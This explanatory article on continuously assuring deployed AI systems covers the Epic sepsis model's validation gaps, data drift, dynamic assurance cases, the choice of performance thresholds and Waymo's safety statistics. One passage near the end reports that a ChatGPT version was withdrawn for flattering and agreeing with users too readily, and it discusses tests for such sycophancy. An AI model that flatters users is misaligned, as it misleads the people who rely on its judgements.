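# Continuous assurance for deployed AI systems: performance thresholds, runtime monitoring and incident reporting

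## What continuous assurance is and why testing before release is not enough

Continuous assurance is the practice of keeping the claim that an AI system is acceptable justified by current evidence for as long as the system is in use, and acting when that claim fails. The idea comes from safety engineering, where people who build aircraft or railways write an argument that their system is safe and attach the evidence. The argument goes out of date faster for AI systems because much of their behaviour depends on the data they receive and the habits of the people around them, which keep changing after the last test. A hospital prediction model from the late 2010s is still one of the best documented examples.

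### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospitals try to catch it before it damages the organs. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use record-keeping software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that gave each patient a new sepsis risk score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic had built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

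Epic reported an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly picked patient who has the condition above a randomly picked patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the same model across 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those hospitalizations. With an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations, and about 12% of those alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, since only 183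 of the sepsis patients, or 7%, were both flagged by the model and not treated in time by clinicians.

Most of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified its cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded scores that came after a clinician had already acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The two sides disagreed about the ground truth, the correct answer or actual outcome against which people judge a system's output.

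A model with ground truth like Epic's can score well by picking up traces of a doctor's suspicion. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that researchers suspected this had happened with Epic's model. In their tests, according to *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny* in Becker's Hospital Review, the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time over the whole hospital stay, but 62% of the time on earlier records only. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives a figure of 53% for records from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

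Epic answered that these studies concerned the old version. It had begun work on a new one in February 2021 and released it in August 2022, with a definition of sepsis that matched the international consensus, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Hospitals could also tune the new model on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found that the new one was better, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old. When the new model was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. More than 100 organizations were still using the original in August 2025.

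Even the improved figures depend on whether evaluators score patients or individual predictions. Most evaluations use each patient's highest score, but a nurse sees every alert. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used both methods at three Boston-area hospitals and got an AUC of 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per prediction, with 24 false alerts for each true one. When they simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each alarm, as many hospitals do, the AUC fell to 0.53. They tested the untuned model in a single hospital network. Wong and colleagues, with tuned models, got 0.75 to 0.85 for single predictions over a 12-hour horizon, so the size of the drop probably varies a lot.

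### Why evidence from before release expires

Part of the problem in the Epic case was that the test measured the wrong thing from the start. But even a perfect definition of sepsis would not have kept the evidence sound, because sound evidence can become unreliable after it is gathered.

The plainest reason is that the system is used in new places. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the first version in two county emergency departments, where it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases and gave a median warning time of zero minutes. The second version transfers better, but still imperfectly. In the four-system validation, the score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's alert setting could catch a very different share of its cases. Wong and colleagues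 attribute some of this difference to how sick the patients are and how common sepsis is at each site.

Deployed systems are also subject to drift, a change over time in the inputs a system receives or in the relation between those inputs and the correct answers. Drift can be fast, as it was when COVID-19 reached hospitals. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after. The number of patients fell by 35%, yet daily sepsis alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may well have been right, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and their remaining patients were sicker. Drift can also be slow. For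 *AI Gone Astray* (2022), researchers trained a replica of Epic's proprietary model on the kinds of data it uses. The replica's AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade of hospital records, though this is only indirect evidence about Epic's own model.

Some changes that affect an AI system are hard to notice. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Shift Happens* gives the example of someone renaming "fever" to "pyrexia" in a drop-down menu in a hospital record system. A sepsis model that looks for the old term may no longer find it, even though the model itself has not changed. Providers can also replace the model without changing the interface, and the hospital then has little evidence of how the new version performs if it tested only the old one.

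People adapt, too. At one major health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to the commentary on failed algorithms. A model that everyone ignores has no clinical effect, whatever its AUC. Adaptation can also go the other way, towards too much trust. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, describe "practical drift", in which operators relax safeguards bit by bit because nothing bad has happened yet. Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along the runway using a camera and a neural network. To get more planes through in good weather, the operator might let the aircraft wander further from the centreline before the system disengages. Each relaxation looks harmless, and the run of uneventful trips hides the rise in risk. (This is a change in how people operate a system, so it differs from drift in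 the data.)

AI agents use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Unlike the sepsis model, an agent can take a different sequence of actions each time it starts from the same point, so a passed test shows only one of its possible behaviours. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) lists this among five ways in which agents break the assumptions of ordinary software testing. Another is that agents change with their memory, updates and the work around them. Of the 262 papers it mapped, 14 dealt mainly with whether a validation remains valid over time.

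### Monitoring, certification and assurance

*Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) distinguishes monitoring, which describes how a system behaves, from assurance, which determines whether its continued use is acceptable. For example, a chart of daily sepsis alerts is monitoring. It becomes part of assurance when someone has decided in advance how many alerts would be too many and has the authority to switch them off.

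Certification usually produces a verdict only once. Safety engineers typically use safety arguments to get a system approved at the design stage (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023, *Dynamic Assurance Cases*), but systems then change in operation. Continuous assurance needs the kind of verdict that certification produces, the kind of observations that monitoring collects, and a rule that connects them.

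An assurance case is a structured argument, with its evidence and assumptions, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. DNV, a firm that sells assurance services, gives the example in *AssuranceOps* of a ship that steers itself. The top claim is that the ship can navigate safely in fog. Narrower claims support it, such as that the vision model works in poor visibility, and test results and simulations support those claims in turn. Writing out the argument this way lets a reader see which claims lose support if a piece of evidence turns out to be bad.

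Assurance cases have a reputation for sitting unused after approval. Habli's slides, *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, quote the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which warned of "a culture of 'paper safety' at the expense of real safety".

### Letting operating data test the argument

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed connecting the safety argument to the running system. In the cycle described in Habli's slides, engineers first identify where the argument is uncertain and link each uncertainty to something measurable. They collect data on those quantities during operation, work out how the data affect their confidence in each claim, and respond by changing the system, the argument or both. Some responses can be written in advance as rules. For example, if part of an argument assumes that air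 traffic stays below a certain density, a rule can delete every branch that depends on that assumption when traffic exceeds that density. Another rule can open an urgent task for an engineer to re-inspect the evidence whenever confidence in a claim drops below a set value.

Confidence needs a number for such rules to work. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, show one way to get it, for a car component that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. Their method splits confidence in the claim "the detector performs well enough" into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With *r* successes, *s* failures and a constant *W*, usually 2, the three are

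*b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + *W*), *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + *W*), *u* = *W*/(*r* + *s* + *W*),

which gives 0.956, 0.043 and 0.001. (The researchers then add some uncertainty by hand, because the test data might be poor.) On the road, a monitor works out the share of nearby cones that the detector misses in each camera frame, and counts a violation when the share passes a threshold. Stretches without violations slowly raise belief in the claim.

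The method penalizes violations more heavily than ordinary statistics would. Adding one new failure to the 106 old ones would lower belief by only about 0.0004, so a detector that had just started to fail would look fine for a long time. The method instead shifts belief directly into disbelief when a violation occurs. This deliberate departure from Bayesian updating makes it react quickly, but the resulting number is no longer strictly a probability. The demonstration also ran in a simulator, where the software has the true position of every cone. A real car lacks this ground truth, and hospitals have the same problem. The 2026 validation took its sepsis labels from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated does not count as a miss.

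### The loop

Continuous assurance is a loop of making a claim about a system, setting thresholds and measuring performance. For example, a hospital about to switch on a sepsis model might claim that on its own wards the model catches enough cases, early enough, to be worth the interruptions its alerts cause. The hospital sets an acceptance threshold, which is the performance the model must reach to be used at all, and an action threshold, which is the measured value at which someone must investigate, restrict or stop it. It then measures the model's performance by comparing alerts with what later happened to the patients.

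One month the share of correct alerts drops below the action threshold. The hospital detects the breach and responds by muting the alerts and going back to screening by nurses. It reports the problem to the provider and, where the law requires it, to an authority. An investigation finds that the renamed menu entry broke the link between the menu and the model. Restoring the link is the corrective action because it removes the cause, whereas muting the alerts only stopped the effects. Before turning the alerts back on, the hospital renews the evidence by testing the repaired model on recent patients. The loop then starts again, possibly with a narrower claim.

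Evidence may need renewing even when nothing has gone wrong, for example because of a new law or technical standard, as *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes for automated vehicles. It may also need renewing separately for different kinds of situation. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) keep a separate estimate for each kind, since a car's camera system can have an acceptable overall failure rate but perform badly in heavy rain.

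The hospital reports an incident when an AI system contributed to harm, and a near miss when the system could have caused harm but did not. If the muted or failing model leaves a patient untreated for six hours and the patient gets worse because of it, that is an incident. If a nurse spots the fever in time, it is a near miss. Laws and databases differ on what counts as an incident. The AI Incident Database has a separate incident entry for the sepsis model because of its high error rates on seriously ill patients, and files *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) under that entry.

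Four parties are involved. The provider, here Epic, develops the model, states what it is for and usually has to repair it. The deployer, here the hospital, chooses the alert setting, monitors the results and can turn the model off. The Norwegian Directorate of Health recommends that health organizations deploying AI check incoming data, periodically validate the model against clinical records and log cases where prediction and outcome disagree. The regulator sets the duties and receives the reports that the law requires. The affected person, here the patient, bears the harm and may never learn that the model produced a score.

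Continuous assurance needs information from both the provider and the deployer. Epic has the model and knows when it changes, while the hospitals have the patients' outcomes. To find out how the second version performed across the country, Wong and colleagues had each of the four health systems run the analysis on its own records and then pooled the results. Their paper appeared more than three years after the release.

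## How to decide what level of performance is acceptable

An acceptance threshold has to specify more than a number. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim that auditors can check as one that specifies the system, the behaviour, the minimum that behaviour must reach, and the test conditions. "This image classifier stays at least 90% accurate in light fog" has that form, but it doesn't explain how the 90% was chosen. Regulators and safety engineers have six main ways of choosing the figure, and the same system can pass under some and fail under others.

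### Six bases for a threshold

The most familiar benchmark is the average human. Statisticians can estimate the average driver's crash rate, and a self-driving vehicle with a lower rate would prevent injuries if it replaced drivers at random. But the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A sober, attentive driver who switches to a vehicle that is only slightly safer than average is probably less safe as a result.

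A careful and competent human driver is a higher bar. The UK government prefers this standard in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), partly because people accept it more readily when they know it is above average. When an earlier government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents thought it too low, and others doubted that vehicles could meet it. The standard is also vague. Crash statistics do not separate careful drivers from careless ones, so the comparison needs either a model of an ideal driver or an examiner's judgement.

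Railway engineers have long used a different comparison: a new system must be no worse overall than the one it replaces. This rule is known by its French abbreviation, GAME, and the Finnish research centre VTT covers it in a report on safety goals, along with the rules MEM and ALARP. GAME doesn't require an absolute numerical target, and it protects people from being worse off after the change. However, it also carries over the old system's faults, and it doesn't help when no comparable system existed before.

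Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) sets a fixed tolerable risk. It starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group, about 2 in 10,000 a year, and allows a new technical system to add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000. Everyone gets the same protection, regardless of who benefits from the system. But the limit applies to each new system separately, so the total permitted risk grows as systems are added.

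Under the British safety-law rule ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), an operator must keep reducing risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. The rule requires more as technology improves, so an operator cannot stop once it meets a lenient threshold. But someone has to put a monetary value on injuries, and testers have no target number to meet before release.

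The last basis is net benefit across the population. It counts all benefits and harms, including the injuries that continue while a better system waits for approval. It also allows gains for some people to offset harm to others. In a paper published by the SCSC, a British club of safety engineers, Philip Koopman and William Widen object to the dominance of this kind of measure and also consider law, ethics, equity and conformance to industry standards.

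Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis drives 100 million km a year in a city of a million people and causes 6 serious injuries over that distance. When this record is compared with invented but plausible figures, half the comparisons suggest it is acceptable and half suggest it is not.

| Basis | What the fleet's 6 injuries compare with | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average human driver | 10 per 100 million km | Pass |
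| Careful and competent driver | 5 per 100 million km | Fail |
| System replaced | 7 per 100 million km, for the city's existing taxis | Pass |
| Fixed tolerable risk | 10 a year, from a limit of 1 in 100,000 per resident | Pass |
| As low as reasonably practicable | 5, after a sensor upgrade that costs £50,000 a year | Fail until fitted |
| Net benefit | 5.5, if half the passengers would have driven (10) and half taken the bus (1) | Fail |

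Some of these verdicts depend on things outside the vehicle. If the fleet doubles, it causes 12 injuries a year and fails the fixed limit, although each taxi drives as before. If only a fifth of the passengers come from buses, the passengers' old trips would have caused 8.2 injuries, and the fleet passes the net-benefit test.

The UK consultation cites peer-reviewed research by Waymo, the US operator, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. The government takes this as evidence that current vehicles perform better than the average driver. Whether they match a careful and competent driver depends on how that standard is defined. The London Assembly Transport Committee also remains unconvinced that figures from US cities will carry over to London's streets (*Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?*, 2026).

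### Why one average is not enough

A crash count gives a scraped bumper the same weight as a dead pedestrian. Weighting each event by severity fixes that, but a weighted average can still hide who gets hurt. RoSPA, a British safety charity, warned the government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can mask important differences. Herd and colleagues found the same problem in a detector trained on street scenes, whose pooled failure rate concealed weaknesses in detecting people. The usual remedy is to set a floor, a minimum that the system must reach in every group or situation that matters.

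An average also doesn't show which kind of error a system makes. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system doesn't flag. Raising one usually lowers the other. The consultancy Innolitics publishes digests of the summaries that manufacturers file with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In one digest, doctors reading images with an AI aid gained 13.6 percentage points of sensitivity, but their specificity fell from 83.2% to 76.1%. Whether that is an improvement depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

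The acceptable level of performance also depends on how common the condition is. Innolitics describes a device with 90.6% sensitivity and 93.1% specificity. In the device's study, where more than half the cases were positive, 89.1% of its alerts were right. If 1% of patients had the condition, only 11.8% of its alerts would be right.

### A model that passes on accuracy and fails on harm

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients for sepsis, and 500 of them have it. The hospital will accept a model if it is at least 90% accurate overall, has a sensitivity of at least 80% both for patients under 75 and for older ones, and has an expected cost no higher than that of screening by nurses.

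Among the 8,000 younger patients, 400 have sepsis and the model catches 360. Among the 2,000 older patients, 100 have sepsis and it catches 60, perhaps because older people with infections run a fever less often. It also raises false alarms for 5% of the patients without sepsis, which makes 475. The model is therefore wrong about 555 patients and 94.5% accurate, comfortably above the line. Accuracy barely differs between the groups, at 94.8% and 93.3%, because most patients in both are healthy. Yet the model misses 10% of the younger sepsis patients and 40% of the older ones, so it fails the floor. (A model that never raised an alarm would be 95% accurate.)

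For the expected cost, let one missed case do as much harm as *w* false alarms. With *M* missed cases and *F* false alarms, the cost is

*C* = *wM* + *F*.

If the hospital's clinicians set *w* at 50, the model's total harm is 50 × 80 + 475 = 4,475. The nurses catch 90% of cases in both groups and raise false alarms for 10% of the other patients, so their total is 50 × 50 + 950 = 3,450. The model therefore does more harm than the nurses, even though it is more accurate.

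The hospital can lower the score at which the model raises an alert. In the last column below, the model catches more cases and raises four times as many false alarms.

| | Model, original setting | Nurses | Model, lower setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 94.5% | 90.0% | 80.8% |
| Sensitivity, under 75 | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| Sensitivity, 75 and over | 60% | 90% | 86% |
| Missed cases | 80 | 50 | 22 |
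| False alarms | 475 | 950 | 1,900 |
| Expected cost (*w* = 50) | 4,475 | 3,450 | 3,000 |

Now the model passes the floor and the cost test but fails on accuracy. The sensible response is to drop the accuracy rule, because it mostly measured how many of the hospital's patients are healthy.

The result still depends on the weight given to a missed case. The original setting beats the nurses if a missed case counts for fewer than about 16 false alarms, and the lower setting beats them if it counts for more than about 34. Between those values, the hospital should keep the nurses. The formula also assumes that staff respond to the 1,900th false alarm as they did to the first, which is doubtful given the record of ignored sepsis alerts.

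### How existing rules set the level

The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines several bases for deciding what is acceptable. The government must write a statement of safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain become safer than they would otherwise have been. The June 2026 draft adds that vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, the date announced in *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). Ministers plan to lay the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

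The draft lists behaviours that an examiner can test, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, rather than setting a crash rate. The government considered targets such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected them. British deployments are too small to show statistically that a vehicle meets such a target, road types differ in risk, some police forces have had trouble with their collision data, and nobody knows a vehicle's crash record on the day it is authorised. The government assumes that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will, collectively, be as safe as those drivers. That is reasonable for people, because a person who has some of these skills usually has the others. But a machine could drive well for an examiner and still misread a rare scene that no person would, so the yearly report on the fleet's actual performance,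 which the Act also requires, is important.

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the same standard for driverless vehicles, requiring them to be at least as safe as a competent human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules were expected to take effect within about a month according to that article, but in early 2027 according to the UK government. Manufacturers will have to keep monitoring and reporting performance after release, according to UN News (2026).

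The European Union's AI Act sets no numerical performance threshold and leaves the provider to choose one. *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout their lifecycle, and their instructions for use must declare that level. *Recital 74* ties "appropriate" to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. A provider that breaches these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

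These duties do not apply yet. Amendments now in force delayed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems built into products have until 2 August 2028, as the Council of the EU announced in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

The draft technical standard in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Work on a separate standard on accuracy has barely begun. DIN, the German standards body, lists the project's start date as 4 August 2026 in *AI trustworthiness framework*.

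US regulators mostly judge medical devices by comparing them with existing ones. The consultancy IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices as of 5 September 2026, and 96.2% of them had reached the market after the manufacturer showed that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This resembles the "no worse than the system replaced" rule, except that the hospital buying the new device may never have used the older one.

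Precedent does produce some numerical thresholds. Shrestha (2025) reviewed 784 clearances and suggests that manufacturers start from a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 and an AUC of 0.9. RAPS's *Chapter 8. Artificial Intelligence-based Software* gives an AUC of 95% for software that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue. These levels are customary for getting through review, and a hospital with rarer cases or more harmful errors has little reason to adopt them as its own thresholds. The criterion also isn't always public. For the device with 90.6% sensitivity, Innolitics could infer only that the result had to be "clinically meaningful".

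UL 4600, a standard for the safety of autonomous vehicles, comes closest to joining thresholds to an assurance case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and engineers must revise the argument. How smoothly a car corners is an SPI only if a safety claim depends on it. A camera's rate of missed detections can become one only after engineers have worked out how many misses the vehicle's other sensors can make up for. The developer therefore derives each threshold from its own safety argument. The March 2023 edition is still current, according to the catalogue entry for UL (2023).

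### Who has the authority to set the level

Under most of these rules, the provider proposes the level and a public body accepts or rejects it. Providers know the most about what their systems can do, but they also gain when the required level is low and bear only part of the harm. That is a good reason to have someone else decide the weights and the floors. The choice of *w* in the sepsis example is a judgement about patients' lives and nurses' time, and a model developer has no special standing to make it.

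Public bodies disagree over who should decide what is acceptable. In London, the national government grants the permit for a driverless passenger service, but the local authority, Transport for London, must first consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee wants Transport for London to hold the whole power because it already licenses the city's taxis. The national government can compare fleets across the country, while a city authority knows its own junctions and bus lanes. Sharing the decision could work if the national government set the minimum requirements and the city could only add to them, for instance by asking for evidence from its own streets.

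The people exposed to the risk seldom help decide what level of performance is acceptable. The UK government did hold six public workshops on its driving standard, and participants described good driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics. There is no comparable procedure for most of what chatbots do, so the provider usually chooses both the measure and the level.

### Harms without an agreed measure

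It is hard to set an acceptable level of flattery. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that agreed with and praised its users too readily, but nobody had fixed in advance how much flattery was too much. Crashes and missed sepsis cases can be counted, but there is no accepted unit of harm for an undeserved compliment, and user ratings are a poor substitute because people often like being flattered.

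Parts of the problem do have a ground truth. Testers can ask a chatbot factual questions, push back against its correct answers, and count how often it gives way. They can also submit the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the verdicts. A provider could then require that a new version do no worse than the old one, without having to decide how much flattery is tolerable. This would catch a sudden change but miss a level of flattery that had been too high all along. It would also miss a slow rise if each version only had to match its predecessor within some margin.

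Another option, suggested by the British approach to driving, is to describe how a careful and competent adviser behaves and have independent examiners judge conversations against that description. Examiners will disagree more about praise for a poem than about a missed stop sign, and their disagreement limits how fine a threshold can be. Interference with fundamental rights raises a similar problem, and the draft European risk standard has an annex on setting acceptability criteria for it. It is probably best to treat thresholds for such harms as provisional and to require a named person to revise them when complaints reveal something the measure leaves out.

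### From acceptance thresholds to action thresholds

Once a model is in use, the hospital should set some of its action thresholds above the acceptance threshold, because by the time a measurement falls to that level, some patients have already had worse care than the hospital promised.

In the sepsis example, the model at its lower setting catches 86% of cases among older patients, and the floor is 80%. Suppose true outcomes take two months to arrive, the hospital needs another month to respond, and the fastest decline it has seen is one percentage point a month. Performance could then fall by three points before the hospital's response takes effect, so the hospital sets the warning level three points above the floor, at 83%, and starts an investigation if performance reaches it.

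The restriction level is the same as the floor. At 80% the claim about older patients has failed, so nurses take over their screening while the model continues with everyone else. The stop level is the point in the cost test where the model's total equals the nurses' total of 3,450. With 1,900 false alarms, the model reaches that total when it misses 31 cases per 10,000 patients, since 50 × 31 + 1,900 = 3,450. Beyond that point the hospital does less harm by returning to the nurses for all patients. If the fallback were worse than the nurses, the model would have to perform worse before the hospital stopped it, because switching off even a mediocre system can harm patients.

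Thresholds for rare events need a different derivation because chance plays a larger part. The 2021 definition of SPIs gives the example of a budget of one incident per 100 million km, where a single incident may be the one that the budget allows. A fleet running exactly at that limit would average half an incident over 50 million km. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives it a 9% chance of two or more incidents over that distance, a 1.4% chance of three or more and a 0.2% chance of four or more. An operator might therefore investigate after two, restrict the fleet to easier roads after three and stop it after four. These counts show when the claim that the fleet is within budget has become hard to believe, but showing that the claim is true takes far more driving.

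The levels also have to reflect severity. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) contains wording that the engineering body proposed in May 2026 for the guidance to the UN rules. Under this wording, a performance problem counts as an unreasonable risk only when its frequency and severity together make it one. A fleet that brakes too hard once a week may need only a repair. But if one crash reveals a software fault that every vehicle shares, the operator should act without waiting for more crashes.

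## How much operation it takes to show that a threshold is met

A system that has never failed may simply not have run for long. Suppose a vehicle fails at a rate *r* per mile and drives *n* miles. If every mile carries the same risk and failures occur independently, the chance of a clean record is very close to exp(−*rn*). To rule out the rate *r* with 95% confidence, a tester needs a clean record so long that a vehicle failing at that rate would achieve it only 5% of the time. Setting exp(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *rn* ≈ 3, so

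*n* ≈ 3/*r*.

The same bound applies to any failure a tester can count. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 1% of sepsis cases, a hospital needs about 300 cases in a row without a miss. The 95% means that a model that misses 1% or more of cases would pass this test at most about 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the model meets the threshold, which also depends on what people knew about the model beforehand.

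In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the bound to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving before release, at least for deaths. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common, so the same calculation for injuries gives only 3.9 million miles.

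Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode when that report came out. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, counted 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. At over 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in early July. But Waymo drove these miles in service, and the bound holds only if nobody has died in a crash involving its fleet. Waymo doesn't publish deaths as a separate category.

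The number of miles required also depends on the human benchmark. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, counted human drivers' crashes in four of Waymo's cities, excluding freeways. They found 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. That benchmark would require only 136 million miles without a fatal crash. The rate is higher than Kalra and Paddock's partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts as two involvements, whereas Kalra and Paddock counted people killed.

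### When failures do occur

If there have been failures, the tester uses the Poisson distribution to find the failure rate that would produce that many or fewer only 5% of the time. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. One death would therefore raise the requirement from 275 million miles to 435 million, and a second would raise it to 578 million. A death counts even if another driver caused it, because the statistics for human drivers include such deaths.

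A two-sided 95% confidence interval leaves 2.5% at each end. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which the observed number of failures or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which that number or more would occur 2.5% of the time.

Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers can take far more driving than showing that it is no worse. If people die at a rate λ₀ with human drivers and λ₁ with the fleet, a test with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about

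*n* = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(λ₀ − λ₁))²

miles. For a fleet that is 20% safer, Kalra and Paddock got 11 billion miles. The difference between the rates is squared, so a large improvement is much easier to demonstrate than a small one. A fleet with a death rate 80% below the human one would have an 87% chance of two deaths or fewer in 578 million miles, which would be enough to show that it was safer. Waymo could drive that far by about the end of 2027.

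These calculations treat the human rate as fixed and exactly known, but it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, mostly because cars got better.

### Waymo's record

Waymo compares its vehicles with the average human driver on ordinary streets in the same areas and counts crashes regardless of fault. It publishes the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, and the approximate counts below are calculated from these. The Poisson intervals treat the human rate as known.

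| Outcome, to June 2026 | Waymo's crashes | Expected with average human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |

The first row is the most impressive result, but also the most sensitive to a few additional crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms that it was, and marks the case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Three additional serious crashes would cut the reduction to about 90%, which would still be large.

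Small counts are a bigger problem in figures for single cities. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but the strength of the evidence varies widely among the three. Average drivers would have had about 10 such crashes over Waymo's mileage in Los Angeles, so having none there is strong evidence that Waymo does better. In Atlanta they would have had about 1.9, and a fleet no better than average would have none 15% of the time. In an earlier update, after 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo put the expected number at 1.2, which makes that chance 30%.

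Waymo's peer-reviewed papers use much the same method. Over 7.1 million miles, its researchers found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than with human drivers. In the paper on 56.7 million miles, which the UK government cited, they split crashes into eleven types and found the largest drop in collisions between vehicles at intersections. A third peer-reviewed paper, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, used insurance claims instead. Over 3.8 million miles, claims for property damage were 76% less frequent, and there were no claims for injury.

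Swiss Re and Waymo later extended the claims comparison to 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. The reductions were 86% and 90% against people driving the newest cars, which have better safety equipment, so vehicle age alone doesn't explain the advantage.

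The IIHS study is the main independent check. Teoh and colleagues found 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, which is 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). Results ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 3% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven very little. San Francisco had 35% fewer.

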